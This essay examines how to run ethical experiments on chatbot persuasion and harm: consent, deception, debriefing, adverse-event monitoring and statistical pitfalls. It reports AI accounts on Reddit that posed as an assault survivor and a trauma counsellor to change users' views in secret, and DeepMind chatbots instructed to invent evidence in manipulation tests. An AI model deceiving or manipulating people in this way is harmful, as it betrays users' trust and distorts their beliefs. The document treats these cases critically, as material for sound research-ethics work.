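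In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied real medical decisions by randomly offering patients at a Chinese public hospital a chatbot before their appointments. Across 11,666 visits, the offer reduced the share of patients who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share who had a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. These outcomes came from medical records, so they did not depend on what patients remembered or wanted to report.

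Patients used the chatbot before only 17% of the visits for which they had access. If the offer affected only those who used it, the effect among users was about 4.6 ÷ 0.17, or 27 points. The hospital also sent a message encouraging patients to use the chatbot, so this estimate holds only if the message had no effect on those who ignored it.

The chatbot attached warnings to about 70% of its mentions of ordinary medicines, but recommended tests without any caution 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this slant explains the results. That is plausible, but the comparison group had no chatbot, and patients who have practised describing their symptoms may get fewer prescriptions regardless of what the chatbot says about medicines. A third group whose chatbot only helped them describe their symptoms would separate the two explanations.

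Fewer prescriptions could mean that patients avoided unnecessary treatment or that they missed care they needed, and the researchers do not claim to know which. Doctors who didn't know which patients had the chatbot could check a sample of the records against clinical guidelines. Patient satisfaction would be a poor substitute for this review, since a patient may be unhappy that the doctor refused an unnecessary antibiotic.

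### When participants guess the purpose

Participants may change their answers because they guess what the researchers hope to find from clues that psychologists call demand characteristics. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites an experiment with more than 12,000 people in which revealing the hypothesis did not alter the results. That is reassuring about surveys, but a warm chatbot may make people more eager to please than a page of text does. If so, demand effects would differ between versions and not cancel out.

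People who see both a warm and a cold chatbot can easily guess what the study is about, so it helps to give each participant only one version. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) used one condition per person for this reason. Researchers can also add a few hundred participants and randomly tell some that they expect the chatbot to persuade people and others that they expect it to fail. If the two groups give similar answers, demand effects are probably small.

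### Fixing the analysis in advance

Before collecting data, researchers should publish the main outcome for each feature, the rules for excluding participants and the planned analysis. Otherwise they could measure eight outcomes and emphasize whichever gave the most striking result. Testing three features on eight outcomes each makes 24 tests. If none of the features had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%.

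The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which the petition experiments used, is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the one in position k with 0.05 × k ÷ the number of tests, and accepts every result up to the last one that falls at or below its limit. Suppose five tests give 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.3. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the method accepts the first three results. Bonferroni would accept only the first. Benjamini–Hochberg allows more false positives, but is designed to keep their average share among the accepted results to 5%.

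The prediction that false claims will not affect attachment needs a different test, because a study can miss an effect by being too small. Researchers should state in advance what effect they would consider negligible, such as 0.1 standard deviations, and check that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. With 1,000 people on each side of the comparison, the interval extends about 0.09 in each direction, so an estimate of 0.03 would not pass, though it would with 2,000 on each side. Detecting differences between subgroups takes many more people.

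### Simulated users and language-model judges

Simulated users are useful for testing the protocol before any human takes part. These tests can reveal that the warm chatbot makes more false claims, or that the exit button appears too late. But simulated users can't lose a real bonus or sleep better, so their choices can't replace those of the participants.

A language-model judge can label thousands of replies, but using the same judge for several measures can make different concepts look related. Desai and colleagues found that two tests ranked models more similarly if both used a language-model judge. Once they accounted for this, whether the tests measured the same concept made no detectable difference. When they sorted the tests into three scoring formats instead of two, measuring the same concept did make the rankings more similar, but only about half as much as sharing a format did.

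*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses human ratings as its main standard, because language-model judges may share biases with the models they rate. It also bars judges from rating models made by the same company. The supplement trial should do both, with people labelling replies from all eight versions without knowing which version wrote them. If a language-model judge wrongly flagged 5% of neutral replies as manipulative and 15% of warm ones, warmth would appear to add 10 percentage points of manipulation even if neither chatbot had manipulated anyone. The judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this.

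## Consent, concealment and debriefing

Informed consent means agreement by someone who knows what taking part involves, but researchers studying hidden influence can't tell participants everything in advance. A participant who reads "This chatbot will invent evidence to make you buy the fast-acting supplement" will probably be harder to persuade than an ordinary customer. If researchers leave that sentence out, her response will be more natural, but she won't have agreed to be deceived.

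Warning participants spoils some studies more than others. In an experiment by Smith and colleagues, labelling manipulative messages greatly reduced a chatbot's influence. But "Sponsored" labels hardly changed what shoppers chose, and chatbots persuaded voters who knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Researchers who think they need secrecy can test whether they do by running a pilot that randomly varies how much they tell participants beforehand.

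Harvard University's *Informed Consent* distinguishes deception, which is intentionally misleading a participant about the nature of the study, from incomplete disclosure, which is deliberately withholding some details. In a study of a chatbot that favours one supplement, telling people that they are testing a new health app when no app exists would be deception, while not telling them which supplement the chatbot favours would be incomplete disclosure.

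### When the rules allow concealment

The Belmont Report, which a US government commission issued in 1979, sets out ethical principles for research with people. It allows incomplete disclosure on three conditions. The study must truly need it, any undisclosed risks must be no more than minimal, and there must be an adequate plan for debriefing participants where appropriate and for sending them the results. The report also bars researchers from hiding risks to get people to take part, and from withholding information just because disclosing it would be inconvenient.

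The Belmont Report also requires truthful answers to direct questions about the research. This creates a problem for studies that give a chatbot a secret goal. If a participant asks whether the chatbot is trying to sell her something and it says no because of its instructions, the researchers have arguably lied to her. They could instead have it reply that it can't discuss its instructions until the end of the study.

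The US Common Rule turns these principles into regulation. It covers research that federal agencies conduct, fund or otherwise regulate, so a company that pays to test its own chatbot may fall outside it. Under the text in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), an ethics board may waive consent or leave out parts of it if:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk;
- it could not practicably go ahead otherwise;
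- any identifiable information it uses is also necessary in that form;
- the change will not harm participants' rights and welfare;
- participants receive further relevant information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

Northeastern University's *Waiver or alteration of informed consent* (2023) treats the last condition as a requirement to debrief people after deception. The University of Pittsburgh notes that the regulations do not provide for deception in research with more than minimal risk.

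An exemption also applies to brief, harmless behavioural experiments with adults who agree to take part. It covers deception only if participants are told in advance that they will be unaware of the study's nature or purposes, or misled about them, and agree to this.

"Minimal risk" means no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine tests. This baseline is ambiguous in the same way as the baseline for coercion. If manipulative advertising and companion apps that pressure users to stay are part of daily life, a study that imitates them might count as minimal risk just because they are common. An ethics board would do better to ask whether the study could leave a participant worse off than if she had spent the time on something harmless.

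Athabasca University's *Principle E* quotes the American Psychological Association's 1982 ethics code, which requires researchers to decide whether the study's value justifies deception, look for a method that avoids it, and explain any deception as soon as possible. Texas State University's *Research Ethics* reproduces a later version, which prohibits deceiving people about research that is likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress, and lets participants withdraw their data once they learn of the deception.

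### Four ways to ask for consent

| Form of consent | What participants know beforehand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | The chatbot's goal and tactics | They may respond differently from ordinary users |
| General consent to being misled | That the study will hide or misstate something until the end | They can't weigh the particular deception, and may become suspicious |
| Consent by a similar group | Little; other people hear the full plan and say whether they would take part | Nobody can consent on another adult's behalf |
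| Renewed consent | Little at first, then everything, with a right to withdraw their data | Withdrawing data doesn't undo the experience |

Asking people similar to the participants whether they would take part works well for finding out which plans people would reject, but it is a poor substitute for the participants' own permission. If 180 of 200 people say yes, about one in ten participants in the real study, or 200 in a trial of 2,000, would probably have refused if asked.

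Renewed consent gives people control over their data, but it can distort the results. Suppose a chatbot moves 1,000 people by an average of 10 points. The 100 people it moved most, by 40 points each, are so annoyed that they withdraw their data. The average among the remaining 900 is 6.7 points. Researchers can't use the withdrawn answers, but they can report how many people withdrew from each group and how far the missing answers could have changed the result.

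General consent is the best starting point for most chatbot trials. Everyone receives the same warning, so comparisons between randomly assigned groups are still fair. The effects may be smaller than among unsuspecting customers, however. As further safeguards, researchers can describe the full plan to a similar group first and ask participants to renew their consent at the end.

### Facebook's altered news feeds

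For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw in their news feeds. Some saw fewer of their friends' posts with positive words, and others saw fewer with negative words. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014 as *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts.

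The users did not know about the experiment. The paper treated their acceptance of Facebook's data policy, required to open an account, as informed consent. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that the project did not need review under its human research programme because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. The journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, did not retract the paper but published an expression of concern that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and allowing participants to opt out.

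Defenders pointed out that Facebook already constantly adjusted its feeds without asking users, and that the measured effect was tiny. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2014 that condemning the study would encourage companies to keep running such experiments without publishing them. Critics replied that users could not learn from a general policy that Facebook might try to alter their mood. Users had no way to decline to take part, and the paper describes no debriefing.

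The defence is fairly persuasive about the average risk, but it doesn't show that asking users for consent was impracticable. Facebook had more than 800 million users at the time. If one in a thousand had agreed to occasional undisclosed experiments, the researchers would have had enough people. Volunteers may differ from other users, but randomly assigning them to different feeds would still have given a fair comparison among volunteers.

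### AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Researchers from the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post 1,783 comments there over four months without telling users, according to The Decoder. They randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply:

- The model saw only the post.
- The model also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their earlier posts.
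- A model trained on comments that had changed people's minds on the forum wrote the reply.

404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts' invented identities included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

After the forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, the researchers said that the university's ethics committee had approved their approach. But a university spokesperson quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* said that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, and that its decisions were "not legally binding". Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*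 (2025) reported that the university stood by the approval and that the principal investigator had received a warning.

Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter review and coordination with online communities, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*.

The researchers argued that prior consent was impractical and that their findings would help people defend themselves against AI manipulation. One of them read every comment to screen out harmful ones. A field experiment has an advantage, because forum users may argue differently if they know they are talking to a machine. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told The Post (2025) that high social value can justify deception in research, but she called informed consent a cornerstone of ethical research.

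Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the study wrong "on both a moral and legal level" and said it broke Reddit's rules and the forum's. Someone who writes about an assault and receives sympathy from a supposed fellow survivor has reason to feel betrayed, whether or not the comment changed her mind.

The case for secrecy is weak because the researchers could have recruited forum users who agreed that some replies to their posts might come from AI, without being told which. Even if the researchers had needed to hide that AI wrote the comments, that would not by itself justify having the AI claim to be an assault survivor. Each deception needs its own justification, so an ethics board's approval to hide the author does not extend to inventing a life story.

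Whether to publish the results is a harder question. The moderators feared that publication would encourage similar experiments. But withholding the results doesn't undo anyone's exposure, and it means the public learns less from the experiment. Under the Common Rule, a review board weighing a study's risks should not count the long-range effects of applying its findings. The board would therefore not count the risk that a political campaign might copy the most persuasive method, even though that may be the public's main worry.

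### Cover stories in the DeepMind study

The participants in Google DeepMind's nine manipulation experiments had signed up through paid work platforms, so unlike the Reddit users they knew they were in a study. But much of what Akbulut and colleagues told them was false:

| Experiment | What participants heard | What was true | What might remain after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | The study had local non-profit partners, and participants could donate part of their bonus to a campaign group | The researchers had invented the organizations | A changed view of a real policy |
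| Finance | They were testing an investment platform, and a replay of past markets would decide what their stake earned | The funds were invented and no replay took place | A preference for riskier funds in general |
| Health | They were testing a health platform and could spend part of their bonus on a trial of a supplement | The supplements were invented | A preference for fast-acting remedies |

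Even the comparison group's cards had a cover story. The health cards, for example, contained invented reviews attributed to a focus group. Participants in the policy experiment were not allowed to leave the browser window, because they might have searched for the non-profits and found nothing.

Some of these inventions have good reasons behind them. A fictional supplement can't make anyone ill, and nobody already has an opinion about it. DeepMind's internal ethics board, chaired by independent academics, oversaw the experiments. The researchers also used their most adversarial instructions only with simulated users, because they considered those instructions unacceptable with people.

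At the end, participants watched a video, read an explanation and had to take a comprehension quiz. The quiz is better than a page of text that people can skip, but the paper reports no measure of belief after the debriefing. An investor could correctly answer that the "Future Innovation Fund" doesn't exist and still be more willing to put her real savings into a technology fund. The effect on policy views is a greater concern because live facial recognition is real, and learning that the petition was fake gives participants no reason to revise their opinion of the technology.

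### How a false impression survives correction

Athabasca University's *Principle H* quotes the American Psychological Association's 1982 rule that researchers should explain the study afterwards and attempt to remove any misconceptions. A well-known experiment had already shown how such an attempt can fail.

In *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (1975), Ross, Lepper and Hubbard asked students to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers told some students that they had done very well and others that they had done badly, regardless of their answers. They then explained that the scores were false and had been decided in advance. Students who had received high scores still rated their ability at the task higher than students who had received low scores rated theirs.

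This is called belief perseverance. One explanation is that people find reasons for a result as soon as they hear it. A student with a high score may remember how well she understands her friends, and she still has that memory after learning that the score was false. A chatbot gives people even more opportunity to do this. Someone who hears that a supplement cures insomnia may recall a bad night it might have prevented and tell the chatbot about it.

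Ross and colleagues also tried a fuller debriefing that explained belief perseverance and how it might affect the student, which generally removed the students' mistaken beliefs about themselves. In *The Perseverance Effect in the Debriefing Paradigm* (2007), McFarland, Cheam and Buehler found that the false impression also disappeared when they told people that their score was false and that the test itself was bogus. People told only that their score was false could still assume that the test was a real measure of ability.

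Research on correcting misinformation is moderately encouraging. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies and found that a small part of the misinformation's effect remained after a correction. Corrections worked less well when the misinformation came from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, or when the correction came late. A fluent chatbot that repeats a claim over five exchanges may meet the first two conditions.

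Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing Works*, followed up 1,547 people a week after showing them fake news stories about COVID-19 and debriefing them in detail. Participants had fewer false memories of the stories and believed them less. A follow-up after a week is better evidence than a quiz on the same day, but a short news story may be easier to retract than a conversation in which the participant supplied some of the arguments. Costello and colleagues did correct participants after a conversation in the conspiracy experiments, but they measured belief only immediately after the correction.

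### Checking that the belief has gone

A debriefing for the supplement trial should name each falsehood separately, for example "No clinical trial of this supplement ever took place." If it says only that "some information was inaccurate", the participant has to guess which. The debriefing should also explain why the claim was convincing, for instance because the chatbot gave an exact number of patients, and warn her that reasons she came up with herself may still make the claim feel true.

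Researchers should then measure the belief again and compare it with that of people who never heard the claim. In this invented example, both groups rate the claim that the supplement cures insomnia from 0 to 100. At the end, both read the same accurate information about it:

| When they rated the claim | Heard the false claim | Never heard it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | 40 | 40 | 0 |
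| After the chat | 65 | 40 | 25 |
| After the debriefing | 40 | 33 | 7 |

After the debriefing, belief among people who heard the false claim returned to 40, but the same information lowered belief to 33 among people who had never heard the claim. By that comparison, 7 of the 25 points remain, or 28% of the original effect. A quiz about which statements were false could miss this remaining effect, because everyone in the first group could have passed it.

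As in the main trial, researchers should decide in advance what difference they would consider negligible. If the limit is 2 points and ratings have a standard deviation of 25, they need at least about 1,200 people in each group to show that the remaining difference is within that limit.

They should also ask about a few true claims, in case the debriefing makes people reject an accurate warning about drowsiness.

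Debriefing should treat opinions about policy differently from false beliefs. A participant who now opposes facial recognition may have heard a sound argument, and researchers have no right to push her back to her earlier view. They should correct the false claims, reveal the chatbot's goal and let her reconsider. Her belief in those claims must return to the comparison group's level, even if she still opposes facial recognition.

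If a difference remains, researchers should offer more help, such as a conversation with a person who can answer questions about the claims. They should offer it to everyone who heard the falsehoods, because a single rating is too noisy to show which individuals still believe them. To improve the debriefing, they can randomly assign people to two versions, then give everyone the one that worked better.

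People who quit early need the debriefing too. If 2% of 10,000 participants close the window during the chat, 200 people may hear the false claims but never reach the video or the quiz. Researchers can send them the corrections through the recruitment platform, along with a contact for problems that appear later.

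## Monitoring for harm that appears later

A debriefing can correct false beliefs at the end of a session, but some harm comes later. A participant in the supplement trial might pass every check that day, stop taking a prescribed medicine a week later because of something the chatbot said, and fall ill a month after that. If the researchers had already closed the study, they would not record the illness.

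### Four time courses

An effect can fade, persist, build up with repeated use, or appear only once access ends or a decision takes effect. Here is an invented example of each, in points of extra distress compared with a control group:

| Time course | After the first session | After four weeks of daily use | Two weeks after access ends | Six months after access ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fades | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
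| Persists | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Builds up with use | 1 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Appears late | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Researchers who measure only after the first session can't tell whether an effect will fade or last. If they measure only at four weeks, they can't tell whether an effect was there from the start or built up over time, and they miss any effect that appears later. They therefore need to measure after the first session, several times during use, within a week or two of access ending, and again months later.

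Some decisions take even longer to do damage. Someone who cancels her home insurance on a chatbot's advice loses nothing until the house floods. Researchers can't wait for that, so they should record the cancellation as a warning sign.

Early harm sometimes fades. *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* describes a trial of an online therapy for people distressed about their appearance. At the start, 32% of those given the therapy reported mild problems such as increased anxiety, compared with 13% of the control group. Three months later, the problems had gone for all but four people. Benefits can fade too. Kirk and colleagues found that friendly chatbots improved people's mood by an average of 2.5 points more than distant ones did, but the improvement from the friendly ones shrank with each session.

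*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) had 124 people answer moral dilemmas alone and again a week later, when some of them discussed the dilemmas with a language model. To test whether any change persisted, it had them answer a third time two weeks after that. Two weeks is a fairly short delay, since shifts in political attitudes seem to keep fading for months. A control group matters as much as the delay. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) instructed its chatbot to raise low ratings of how immoral an act was and lower high ones, but regression to the mean would also move ratings in those directions.

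Single-session studies miss effects that build up over time. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants who used a friendly chatbot for a month believed more strongly that AI is actually conscious than those who used a distant one, by 4.9 points. There was no detectable difference after a single session.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks. Most of them used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations during the study and 0.16 two weeks after it. At the later survey they also felt more competent and more autonomous, by 0.18 standard deviations each, although neither difference had been statistically significant when the two weeks without AI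 ended.

These benefits of stopping suggest that using AI causes small harms that nobody would notice while everyone still had access. The two-week group still reported using AI less at the later survey, so they may have been less lonely because of their current habits rather than the earlier break. This weakens the evidence that the effect persists. The differences in competence and autonomy may also have existed at the first measurement but been too small to detect.

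People can also get worse after access ends for reasons unrelated to the program. In *Feasibility and Preliminary Efficacy of Web-Based and Mobile Interventions*, a trial with working adults, 1.1% to 8.9% of participants got reliably worse while they had access to the programs, depending on the measure, and 2.4% to 12.4% did so afterwards. The rates were similar in the control group, so the programs probably didn't cause the decline.

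### A plan borrowed from clinical trials

Drug trials have a standard procedure for finding harm, which starts with a definition of an adverse event. *Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions* (Gómez Bergin, Valentine and colleagues, 2023) quotes international guidelines that define this as an "untoward medical occurrence". An adverse event is serious if it involves death or danger to life, a hospital stay, disability, a birth defect or another medically important event.

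A chatbot trial needs a longer list of harms than a drug trial does. It could include stopping a prescribed medicine, losing more than a set sum of money, breaking off a friendship on the chatbot's advice, and trying but failing to use the chatbot less. In *USleep*, a trial of audio features in a sleep app, the negative effects participants reported included relying on the app to fall asleep when they didn't need it, which a list written for drugs could easily miss. *USleep* also counted someone's sleep as meaningfully worse only if the score changed by more than 5.4 points, a cutoff from earlier research. Researchers should fix such a cutoff in advance, like the rest of the analysis.

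Researchers should then ask all participants, including the control group, about these events at regular intervals. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* asked participants to report any health problem, whatever its cause. In the group with the AI app, 37% reported at least one, compared with 38% of the control group. Without the control group, the 37% could have looked like a sign of harm from the app.

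For each event, someone has to grade how severe it was and how likely the chatbot was to have caused it. It helps to ask whether the problem began after the person started using the chatbot, whether they had ever had it before, and what they think caused it. These judgements are often difficult. *Adverse Events Reporting in Digital Interventions Evaluations for Psychosis* collected 593 reports from 18 evaluations. The researchers who ran the evaluations judged only 4.9% of the events to be related to the treatment or the trial, but in 9.6% of the reports it was unclear what had happened.

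Comparing randomly assigned groups gives better evidence about cause. If 40 people in one group stop taking a medicine and 20 in the other do, the first group's chatbot probably contributed to some of the extra cases, even if each case looks like a coincidence on its own. The person who grades the events should be independent of the company and shouldn't know which chatbot each participant used.

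A stopping rule sets out in advance when to pause the trial. Suppose 1,000 people use each of two chatbots, and 1% of people would have a serious event during the trial anyway. The table shows how two possible rules would perform in a single check at the end:

| Pause a chatbot if it has at least | Chance of pausing a harmless chatbot | Chance of pausing one that doubles the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 more serious events than the other | 2% | About half |
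| 6 more serious events than the other | 11% | 80% |

Checking every week would catch harm sooner but produce more false alarms. The lower threshold is usually the better choice, because a needless pause lasts a few days, while a missed harm continues. A single death or suicide attempt should trigger a pause until the independent reviewer has examined it. Gómez Bergin and colleagues cite a 2014 review that found only one mental health trial that ended early because of unacceptable adverse events. This is weak evidence of safety, because none of the main results papers in that review reported adverse events.

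Participants also need someone they can still contact after the last session, who can refer them to a doctor or a crisis service. Those who drop out need this contact as much as those who finish, and researchers should ask them why they left.

### How often trials leave this out

Mental health researchers have more reason than most to look for harm, but many barely do so in their trials of digital treatments. Gómez Bergin and colleagues examined 23 completed trials whose plans and main results had both been peer reviewed. Seven did not mention adverse events in any document, and only six reported any in their main results. No more than five addressed whether an event was related to the treatment. Two described adverse events as "not applicable", although in both trials more people dropped out of the treatment group than the control group. Several trials reported no adverse events but gave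 reasons for dropout that met the definitions of an adverse event used by other trials in the sample.

Many recent studies also fail to report adverse events. *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions* reviewed 37 studies with young people, published between 2019 and 2024. Only 12 described how they assessed adverse events, and eight reported them as an outcome. *Adverse Events of Mood Monitoring and Ambulatory Assessment* found that 15 of 77 studies reported adverse events, and that they did so by counting the people who dropped out, which misses anyone who was harmed but stayed.

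Regulation may improve monitoring. Gómez Bergin and colleagues report that the two trials of products classified as medical devices monitored harm much more thoroughly than the other 21.

### A harm button that nobody needed

Kirk and colleagues took more precautions than most of these trials. During every conversation, participants could press a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers. They used it only for technical problems. Each week, the researchers debriefed participants with educational material suited to what they had been discussing. A longer closing protocol explained the aims of the research and included resources on relationships with AI.

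Those technical reports show that the button worked and that some people knew where it was. The lack of other reports suggests that few people became acutely distressed during a conversation. But the button was available only during conversations, so it could not pick up a sleepless night or a quarrel at home. Someone who is upset may also just close the window. A button is especially bad at detecting harm that builds up slowly, because no single conversation seems bad enough to report. The researchers learned of participants' growing sadness at parting only by asking about it every week.

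*Missing data as data* makes a similar point about burglaries. If 99% of a city's residents say they have had no burglary, burglary there is probably rare, but if 10% say so and the rest don't answer, it could be common. Not pressing a button is closer to not answering than to saying that nothing is wrong.

The paper's main text describes no contact with the month-long group after its final day, whereas the single-session group answered a survey five weeks later. The people with the most exposure therefore had the shortest follow-up, and it is not known how long their sadness lasted.

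Researchers can survey participants weeks after a trial ends. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. In a survey four weeks after the trial ended, the researchers found that the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion.

### What zero events can rule out

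Suppose that 2,000 people complete a trial and none has a serious adverse event. The true risk may still be above zero. If each person's risk is p, the chance of seeing no events among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest risk reasonably compatible with the result is the one that would make this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If no one in a trial of 2,000 people is seriously harmed, the upper 95% limit on the rate of serious harm is about 3 ÷ 2,000, or 0.15%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In a service with a billion users, 0.15% is 1.5 million people. The true number could be zero, but a trial of this size can't distinguish a harmless chatbot from one that seriously harms a million people.

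The limit also holds only if researchers would have noticed every event. For any claim of zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search was, how many people took part and for how long. If the researchers would have noticed only one event in five, the limit rises to 0.75%, or 7.5 million people. For the harm button, the rule gives an upper limit on how many people would use it to report harm, which may be far fewer than the number harmed.

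The 0.15% limit applies only to the length of the trial. If the trial lasted a month and the risk were the same every month, the limit for a year would be about 1.8%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If 100 of the 2,000 participants were over 75, the limit for that age group would be 3%.

### When the people who are harmed leave

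Harm can also go missing because the people who suffer it are more likely to drop out. In this invented trial, a chatbot doubles the rate of harm from 5% to 10%, and half of the people it harms leave before the final survey. Everyone else has a 10% chance of leaving:

| | Chatbot group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| People at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmed | 100 | 50 |
| Harmed people who leave | 50 | 5 |
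| Unharmed people who leave | 90 | 95 |
| Harm rate among those who stay | 50 ÷ 860 = 5.8% | 45 ÷ 900 = 5.0% |

The real difference is 5 percentage points, but the final survey shows a difference of 0.8 points. The dropout rates are 14% and 10%, a gap that many readers would overlook.

Equal dropout rates don't guarantee safety either. Over a month of daily sessions, Kirk and colleagues lost only about 9% of the people who had started using the chatbot, at similar rates in every group. That is a good result, but people might leave a distant chatbot because it bores them and a friendly one because they are getting too attached.

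Longer studies lose far more people. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and tried to reach them again about a year later. Only 439 (37%) answered. Those who had kept up heavy social use of chatbots had lower well-being, though the chatbots may not have been the cause. There is no follow-up data on how the other 743 were doing.

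Researchers can show how much missing data matters by assuming that every participant with missing data got worse. *Internet- and mobile-based anxiety and depression interventions for children and adolescents* describes a study in which nobody who finished had become significantly more depressed. Under this assumption, the share who got worse rose to 11% in the treatment group and stayed at 0% in the control group.

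Heavy dropout makes the range too wide to be useful. *Effects of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Smartphone App on Patient Empowerment* had data on adverse events for only 211 of the 523 people assigned to the app, and 48 of these reported suicidal thoughts. The true figure could be anywhere from 9% to 69%, depending on how many of the other 312 also had suicidal thoughts.

Statistical corrections can narrow the range, but they require assumptions about the missing people. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, 86% of the two-week group finished, compared with 74% of the one-day group, perhaps because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the others less than $6. The researchers assumed that people who left would have answered much like those who stayed and had the same recorded characteristics and earlier answers. A second method, which gave more weight to the kinds of people who tended to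 leave, produced similar results. Neither method can correct for events that nobody recorded, such as a crisis that began after a participant's last survey.

It is better to contact some of the people who left. In the invented trial, researchers could randomly pick 40 of the 140 people who left the chatbot group and offer each a generous payment for a ten-minute phone call. If all 40 answered, about 14 would report harm, which suggests that about 49 of the 140 were harmed. Adding the 50 harmed people who stayed gives 99 out of 1,000, close to the true 10%.

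## Why an average effect of zero can hide harm

Suppose a trial loses nobody, records every outcome, and finds that people who used a chatbot were no worse off on average than people who did not. The company that runs the chatbot might conclude that it is safe for everyone. Here is why that doesn't follow:

1. An average effect is a weighted mean of the effects in different groups of people, and each group's weight is its share of the participants.
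2. A mean near zero can therefore come from benefits to some people that cancel harm to others, or from serious harm to a group so small that it barely moves the mean.
3. Trials often leave out the people at most risk or include very few of them.
4. So an average effect near zero doesn't show that susceptible people are safe.

A trial can miss harm if its recruitment rules exclude the people most affected. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, ChatGPT users could take part only if they would accept $40 a week to give up AI assistants. This excluded anyone unwilling to go two weeks without AI for that amount, and those people may be the ones whom AI affects most. Randomized trials of antidepressants have a similar problem. They "have typically excluded suicidal patients", according to *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants*, even though doctors most need to know how the drugs affect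 those patients.

A representative sample doesn't solve this. Kirk and colleagues recruited adults who matched the British population in age, gender and race. Only 4% of them, or about 80 people, had been using AI every day for companionship or emotional support.

### How a small group disappears

Suppose 10% of people would become seriously distressed in a given month without a chatbot. The chatbot doubles that risk to 20% in a susceptible 5% of people and changes nothing for the rest. The rate among everyone who uses it is:

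0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 20% = 10.5%

The trial is therefore looking for a difference of half a percentage point. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates at the usual 5% level, each arm of the trial needs about this many people:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the rate without the chatbot and p₁ is the rate with it. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% threshold and 0.84 to the 80% chance.

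| Who takes part | Distressed without the chatbot | Distressed with it | People needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only susceptible people | 10% | 20% | About 200 |
| The general public, of whom 5% are susceptible | 10% | 10.5% | About 58,000 |
| The public after screening that leaves 1% susceptible | 10% | 10.1% | About 1.4 million |

The sample-size formula squares the difference, so diluting it to a twentieth of its size multiplies the required sample by almost 300. Screening out vulnerable people protects them during the trial, but it makes the trial nearly useless for finding out whether the chatbot would harm them.

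A trial of the general public with 2,000 people in each arm would detect the half-point difference only about 8% of the time. About 100 people in each arm would be susceptible, and comparing only those people would detect the harm about half the time. But researchers can make that comparison only if they know beforehand who is susceptible and record it.

### Harms and benefits that cancel

A larger trial can detect an average effect that is diluted by unaffected users, but not one where benefits and harms cancel out. Suppose a chatbot raises well-being by 2 points in 80% of its users and lowers it by 8 points in the other 20%. The average effect is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0, and a trial with a million participants would only make researchers more certain of that average.

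Antidepressants may raise suicide risk at some ages and lower it at others. *Antidepressants and Suicide Risk* describes research in which SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, were associated with more attempted or completed suicides among adolescents and fewer among adults, including those over 65. Randomized trials support the finding about young people. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) pooled 24 trials with 4,400 young patients and found suicidal thoughts or behaviour in about 4% of those on the drugs and 2% of those on a placebo, according to *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants*. None of the patients died by suicide.

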